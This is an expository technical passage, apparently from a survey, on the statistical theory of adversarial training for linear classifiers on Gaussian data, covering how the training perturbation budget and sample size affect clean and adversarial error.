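When data are scarce, training with a perturbation budget ε_train larger than the test budget often works better than matching the two. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, calculated the adversarial error as a function of ε_train for a fixed test budget. They used two Gaussian classes with noise of standard deviation 1 and a mean vector of length 1 whose entries follow a normal distribution. Training minimised the hinge loss under l-infinity attacks with an L2 penalty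 of λ = 0.0001. They checked the theory with simulations in 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs.

Taheri and colleagues found that the best ε_train was typically larger than the test budget and rose as the number of examples per dimension fell. The test budgets were 0.5 and 0.9 in rescaled units, or 0.035 and 0.064 per coordinate in the simulations. No classifier can have an adversarial error below 25.9% at the first budget or 33.3% at the second, according to the soft-thresholding formula for two Gaussian classes.

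They kept λ at a tiny value throughout, so their curves do not show how a stronger penalty would shift the best ε_train. At the opposite extreme, with a very strong L2 penalty, the trained weights can be worked out by hand for the same data. As with the logistic loss, they are proportional to the average example (each input multiplied by its label) after soft-thresholding by ε_train.

Each entry of the average example is the true mean plus sampling noise. In rescaled units, the true means have variance 1 and the noise has variance d/n. The best estimate of a true mean is therefore the observed average divided by 1 + d/n. The best weights for a test budget ε soft-threshold this estimate by ε, which gives the same direction as soft-thresholding the average itself by ε(1 + d/n). Hence

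best ε_train = ε(1 + d/n).

The next table gives the adversarial errors from this calculation at a test budget of 0.5.

| Examples per dimension, n/d | ε_train = 0 | ε_train = 0.5 | ε_train = 1 | ε_train = 2 | Best ε_train | Error at the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 39.8% |
| 1 | 37.9% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 1.0 | 35.4% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.6 | 28.6% |

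The pattern agrees with what Taheri and colleagues found under a weak penalty. The extra threshold is there to remove sampling noise, so it matters less as the data grow. Matching the budgets gives an error at most 1.4 percentage points above the lowest in any row. Training with too large a budget can give a higher error than not training against attacks at all. With five examples per dimension, the error is almost six percentage points higher at ε_train = 2 than at ε_train = 0.

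Weakening the penalty probably raises the best ε_train further, because the easy examples lose influence and the weights then depend on fewer examples. The weights therefore contain more sampling noise, as if n were smaller. This prediction is extrapolated from the strong-penalty formula, and finding the size of the shift would require solving the full equations at several values of λ. In practice, one would tune ε_train and λ together on validation data.

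For Euclidean attacks on the same two classes, Taheri and colleagues found that raising ε_train always lowered both the clean and the adversarial error. Here training on perturbed inputs takes the place of a ridge penalty. Like a strong ridge penalty, a larger ε_train keeps more examples on the sloping part of the loss, which evens out their influence. However, ε_train can't be raised indefinitely, because a large enough value makes all the weights zero. When the labels instead came from a linear rule and the inputs from a single cloud, adversarial training did not noticeably lower the adversarial error.

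### What ε_train does to the clean error

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi studied the same two-class model without a penalty, in simulations with 400 dimensions and 100 trials per setting. Their clean-accuracy curves isolate the effect of ε_train because no attack takes place at test time, but in their curves for accuracy under attack, the training and test budgets rise together, so the effect of ε_train can't be separated out.

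Under Euclidean attacks, clean accuracy stayed constant as long as some classifier could fit all the attacked training examples, because these attacks leave the maximum-margin direction unchanged. Accuracy rose beyond this separability threshold, where more examples influence the weights.

Under l-infinity attacks, clean accuracy fell as the budget grew, rose after the threshold, then fell again at larger budgets. The second fall is consistent with the loss of signal that soft thresholding causes. With half as many examples as dimensions, the data stayed separable at every budget tested, so clean accuracy only fell.

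At some sample ratios, even the accuracy under attack rose for a while past the threshold as the attack grew stronger, because the improvement in the trained weights outweighed the extra damage.

### Which directions can be defended for free?

Whether adversarial training costs clean accuracy also depends on where the attacker can move the inputs. Tanner and colleagues study this with a model that divides the coordinates into blocks. Each block has its own input variance, its own typical size of true weight and its own exposure to the attacker. The trainer also chooses a defence strength D for each block. With two blocks, and up to a scaling factor, training subtracts

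ε_train × √(D₁‖w₁‖₂² + D₂‖w₂‖₂²)

from every margin, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two blocks. A larger D₁ makes weight on the first block more expensive.

A classifier can resist attacks along directions unrelated to the label without increasing its clean error. Suppose the true rule uses only the first of two coordinates, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move only the second, by up to 0.5. A classifier with weights (1, 0.5) has a clean error of 15% and an adversarial error of 25%. Removing the second weight brings both to zero. Tanner and colleagues found the same in their model when data were plentiful. When the attack concentrated on directions that were on average perpendicular to the true weights, raising ε_train lowered the adversarial error until it equalled the clean error, leaving a boundary error of zero.

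A trade-off arises when the attacker can perturb inputs along directions that the true rule relies on. Suppose the true weights are now (1, 1) and the attacker can move only the first coordinate, again by up to 0.5.

| Weights | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0% | 27.6% |
| (0.5, 1) | 10.2% | 21.4% |
| (0, 1) | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Reducing the exposed weight discards information about the label but also limits what the attacker can do, so the adversarial error is lowest at an intermediate weight. In Tanner and colleagues' calculations, a single value of ε_train was likewise best when the attack pointed along the true weights, so one would have to find that value by validation.

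An attacker with the same l-infinity budget for every coordinate attacks both kinds of direction at once. Tanner and colleagues studied the equivalent question for Euclidean attacks, using two blocks of features that were equally informative without an attack but differed in robustness. Training that defended the less robust block more strongly raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, and the sum of the two could rise or fall.

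Defending all coordinates equally worked well. The robust coordinates have larger margins, so the training attack affects them less, and a uniform defence mainly protects the fragile ones. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, Tanner and colleagues found it effective either to defend all directions equally or to defend each in inverse proportion to its variance.

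## Does more training data close the gap?

The bounds on the adversarial generalisation gap shrink like 1/√n, so more data eventually closes the gap. The number of examples needed depends on the perturbation size ε, and even a classifier with no gap can have a high adversarial error.

### One example or √d examples?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a sample large enough for low clean error can be far too small for low adversarial error. They use the model with two Gaussian classes. The mean vector μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has magnitude about 1. The noise σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), and ε is at most 1/4.

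Under these assumptions, one training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. The classifier simply uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. An average of n such examples also brings the adversarial error down to 1%, but only once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. (If ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example still suffices.)

The extra examples are necessary because the noise affects the two parts of the worst-case margin differently. With a single example, each weight is its true mean plus noise of size σ. This noise mostly cancels in w·μ, which stays near d, but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values and is about 0.8σd when σ is large. At ε = 1/4, the attack therefore removes the entire average margin once σ exceeds about 5. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

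The table applies the exact error formula to means that are all 1 in size, with σ = 0.6d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25. It uses typical values for w·μ and the norms.

| Dimension d | Clean error, one example | Adversarial error, one example | Examples needed for 1% adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 72% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | about 170 |

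No other learning algorithm can do much better, whether or not its classifier is linear. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the expected adversarial error is almost 50% when σ is of order d^(1/4) and n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d. They draw the true means at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. The best estimate of each mean from n examples then has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d estimates is about √(2 ln d) times that. If the largest is below ε, the attacker can subtract the vector of estimates from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the training sample, both classes then have the same distribution, so the same two perturbations, one per class, work against every algorithm trained on that sample.

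More data removes almost all of the adversarial error in this problem. The means are about four times as large as ε, so a classifier built from their true values would rarely misclassify a perturbed input.

### Inputs with only two values

The need for extra examples also depends on the kind of classifier. In a second model, each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for the class with probability 1/2 + τ. The two classes have opposite patterns. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

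For τ of this order and ε below 3τ, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear classifier has close to 50% adversarial error unless n is at least of order ε²d/ln d. When ε is comparable to τ, this is again about √d examples. When ε exceeds 2τ, no amount of data helps a linear classifier, because each coordinate's average is only 2τ in size. The average margin is therefore at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the attack makes it negative.

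A classifier that first replaces each coordinate by its sign avoids the problem. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the sign of a +1 or −1, so this step removes the perturbation. One training example is then enough for an adversarial error of 1% at any ε below 1. By contrast, when τ = 0.1, for instance, linear classifiers already fail at ε = 0.2.

Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and adding a similar thresholding step to a neural network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than adversarial accuracy did.

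### The signal left after the attack

Dan and colleagues give sharper rates for two Gaussian classes when there are many more examples than coordinates. They measure difficulty by r, the distance between the class centres after the best attack, in units of the noise. For l-infinity attacks and independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, r is 2/σ times the L2 norm of the soft-thresholded mean vector. The lowest possible adversarial error is then Φ(−r/2).

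They estimate the means and the noise from the data and then compute the best classifier for those estimates. Its adversarial error exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order

r e^(−r²/8) × d/n.

They also prove that no method can improve on the rate e^(−r²/8) × d/n for every problem with the same r, apart from factors that matter little when r is large. Clean classification with a signal of the same size r has essentially the same rate. The excess falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bounds.

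A larger perturbation budget therefore raises both the lowest possible error and the number of training examples needed to approach it. The table shows this for 100 coordinates with mean 0.4 and σ = 1.

| Budget ε | Signal left, r/2 | Lowest adversarial error | e^(−r²/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.61 |

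Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 multiplies the last column by about 400, so coming within the same number of percentage points of the best classifier takes very roughly 400 times as much data. For Euclidean attacks with σ = 1, the factor is e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2) as long as ε is below ‖μ‖₂. This factor stays modest while ε is at most about 1/‖μ‖₂, but it can grow exponentially with d when both ‖μ‖₂ and ε are large.

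The rate holds only if training accounts for the attack. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, ε = 0.1 and up to 12,800 examples, Dan and colleagues compared their method with the plain average of the examples. Their method's excess error kept falling, while the plain average's levelled off above zero. When the first mean is 1.1 and the others are 0.1, this permanent excess is 4 percentage points according to the formulas.

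### Can more data raise the clean error?

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study a different gap, the clean loss of an adversarially trained classifier minus that of an ordinarily trained one. They again use Gaussian classes and l-infinity attacks, but their loss is linear, −y w·x. Scaling up the weights can lower this loss without limit, so they restrict every weight to between −W and W.

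Suppose all means equal μ. If ε_train is below μ, the gap first widens with more data and later shrinks to zero. It widens at least until n reaches 2 ln(1/(1 − ε_train/μ)) × (σ/μ)², a threshold that grows without limit as ε_train approaches μ. If ε_train is above μ, the gap widens at every n.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use the same loss and limits but look at the adversarially trained classifier's own clean loss. They report three ranges of ε_train:

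- well below μ, more data always lowers the loss
- just below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again
- at or above μ, the loss eventually rises.

Both papers rely on a formula for the trained weights that is wrong in one case. Let u_j be the average of coordinate j over the training set, after multiplying each example by its label. If |u_j| < ε_train, the formula gives the coordinate a weight of size W with the opposite sign to u_j. That adds W(|u_j| + ε_train) to the training loss, while a weight of zero adds nothing. With the correct weight of zero, the gap that Chen and colleagues report is half as large but widens and shrinks at the same sample sizes. The middle range that Min and colleagues report disappears, and more data lowers the expected clean loss for every ε_train up to μ.

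The table shows the corrected expected clean losses for a single coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1.

| Examples n | Ordinary training | ε_train = 0.9 | ε_train = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.89 | −0.56 | −0.21 |
| 25 | −0.99 | −0.60 | −0.11 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.84 | 0.00 |

At ε_train = 0.9, adding training data first widens the gap between adversarial and ordinary training from 0.03 to 0.39, then narrows it. The adversarially trained classifier improves with each increase in data, but the ordinary one improves faster at first. At ε_train = 1.5, more data is harmful because it makes the average more accurate, and an accurate average lies below ε_train. Training then sets the weight to zero, so the classifier can only guess.

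If an L2 penalty replaces the limit W, the trained weight becomes u_j soft-thresholded by ε_train and divided by 2λ. The choice of λ doesn't affect the weight's sign or whether it is zero. But the expected clean loss rises with n at every positive ε_train. For ε_train = 0.9, the average weight falls from 0.67/(2λ) with one example to 0.1/(2λ) with unlimited data, because noisy averages are often large. The predictions still improve, since the chance that the weight has the correct sign rises from 52% to 100%. Adding an L1 penalty while keeping the limit W is equivalent to raising ε_train by λ, so more data becomes harmful sooner.

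Min and colleagues ran an experiment with support vector machines and an L2 penalty, using two coordinates that each had a mean of 1 and noise of 1. As n grew, the clean hinge loss fell when ε_train was small and rose when it was large. The switch came at an ε_train between 0.5 and 0.7. But the two coordinates are interchangeable, so with unlimited data they get equal weights for any ε_train below 1. Equal weights give the best possible direction, so the clean error tends to its minimum of 7.9% even where the hinge loss rises.

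More training data can also increase clean error. In another experiment, Min and colleagues trained a classifier that only chooses a cut-off on a line, with class means of ±1 and noise of 1, to minimise the number of training mistakes under attack. For ε_train up to 0.5, clean error fell with more data, apart from the first few examples. For ε_train between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell, and for ε_train above 1, it kept rising.

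They also prove such a result for a non-linear classifier with a step-shaped boundary. At each of N positions along a line, a positive point lies at height μ and a negative one at −μ. To protect a positive training point, the boundary must pass at least ε_train below it. If ε_train exceeds 2μ, the boundary also passes below the negative point at that position and mislabels it. Each additional training example then raises the expected clean error, whereas the clean error is always zero when ε_train is below 2μ.

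### When adversarial training raises the adversarial error

With few examples, adversarial training can increase the error it is meant to reduce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this for attacks aimed at the signal in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. In their main simulations, the first coordinate of each input is 6y, where y is the label, so it gives the label without noise. The other coordinates, which outnumber the training examples, are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than 6, so the true label never changes.

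Training leads to the robust maximum-margin classifier. The attack during training reduces the first coordinate to 6 − ε_train but leaves the noise alone. Because there are so many noise coordinates, some combination of them also separates the training examples, with a margin γ that is typically about √((d − 1)/n) for noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier weights the signal and this combination in the ratio 6 − ε_train to γ, which gives

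adversarial error = Φ( −(6 − ε_train)(6 − ε)/γ ).

The error therefore rises with ε_train at every test budget ε below 6, including ε = 0. The table uses d = 1,000, ε = 4.5 and the typical value of γ.

| Examples n | Adversarial error, ε_train = 0 | Adversarial error, ε_train = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 41% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 16% |

The attack during training makes the signal look weak, so the classifier relies more on chance patterns in the noise. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to small attacks limited in their total absolute change, which are most effective when they change only the signal coordinate. The theorem does not cover l-infinity attacks, which also penalise weights on noise coordinates when used in training.

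A ridge penalty would not prevent the harm. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are nearly proportional to the average attacked example. That average has signal 6 − ε_train and noise of length about √((d − 1)/n), so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same as before. An L1 penalty does prevent the harm in the table's second row. The largest noise coordinate of the average example is typically about 0.5, while the remaining signal is 1.5. For any λ between 0 and 0.75, minimising the average logistic loss then sets every noise weight to zero, and the classifier makes no mistakes at ε = 4.5. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that classifiers with the largest L1-normalised margin can be misled too. This calculation rules that out here, but not when ε_train reduces the signal below the noise.

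Neural networks showed the same dependence on sample size. For images of birds under adversarial lighting, adversarial training raised the adversarial error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. Its effect reversed in a similar way for CIFAR-10 images with small black masks. Early stopping did not remove the increase in error seen with few training images.

### What remains when data are plentiful

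The effect of ε_train on error can vanish as the amount of training data grows. Proposition 4.1 of Tanner and colleagues applies to data from a single Gaussian whose coordinates all have the same variance, typical true weight and exposure to a Euclidean attack. For large enough α = n/d, the adversarial errors with and without adversarial training differ by less than M₁/α and the clean errors by less than M₂/α, where M₁ and M₂ do not depend on α.

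With unlimited data, the trained weights point along the true weights because the inputs and the attack are rotationally symmetric. Changing ε_train alters only the length of the trained weights, which does not affect predictions. The same is true of changing an L2 penalty, provided that neither ε_train nor the penalty is large enough to set all the weights to zero.

With more training data, the adversarial error levels off at a constant, which is zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attack. Without label noise, this constant is the adversarial error of the true rule. It is 38.3% for an attacker who can shift scores by half a standard deviation. If only consistent perturbations count, more data can remove this error too.

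The proposition does not always hold for l-infinity attacks. These attacks are not equally strong in all directions, so ε_train can change the direction of the weights even with unlimited data. It can also do so under Euclidean attacks when the coordinates differ in variance or exposure.

The earlier example with 101 coordinates shows the parts of the error separately. One coordinate has mean 1.5 and the other hundred have mean 0.1, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Under a very strong L2 penalty, the weights are the average example soft-thresholded by ε_train.

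| Examples n | Adversarial error, ε_train = 0 | Adversarial error, ε_train = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| unlimited | 12.2% | 8.1% |

With 100 examples and no adversarial training, the adversarial error is 17.4%. More data can remove 5.2 points. Another 4.1 points come from training for the wrong perturbation size, and more data can't remove them. The remaining 8.1 points are the lowest error any classifier can reach at this ε.
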